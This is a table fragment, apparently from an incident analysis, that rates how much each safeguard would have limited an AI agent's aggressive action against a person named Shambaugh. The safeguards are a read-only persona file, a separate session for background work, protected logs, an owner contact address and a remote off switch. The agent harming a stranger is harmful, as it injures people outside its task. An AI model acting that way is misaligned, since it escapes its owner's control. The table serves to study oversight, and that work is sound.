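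| Read-only persona file | Limited at most, if the agent wrote the aggressive lines | No difference | No difference |
| Separate session for background work | Probably no difference | Probably no difference | No difference |
| Protected logs | No difference to the attack, but they could show who ordered it | No difference, but they could show the cause | No difference, but they could help restore the stranger's place |
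| Owner's contact address | Limited: Shambaugh could have complained privately | No difference | No difference |
| Off switch that works remotely | No difference, because the owner left the agent running | Limited, if he used it quickly | No difference to a single cancellation |
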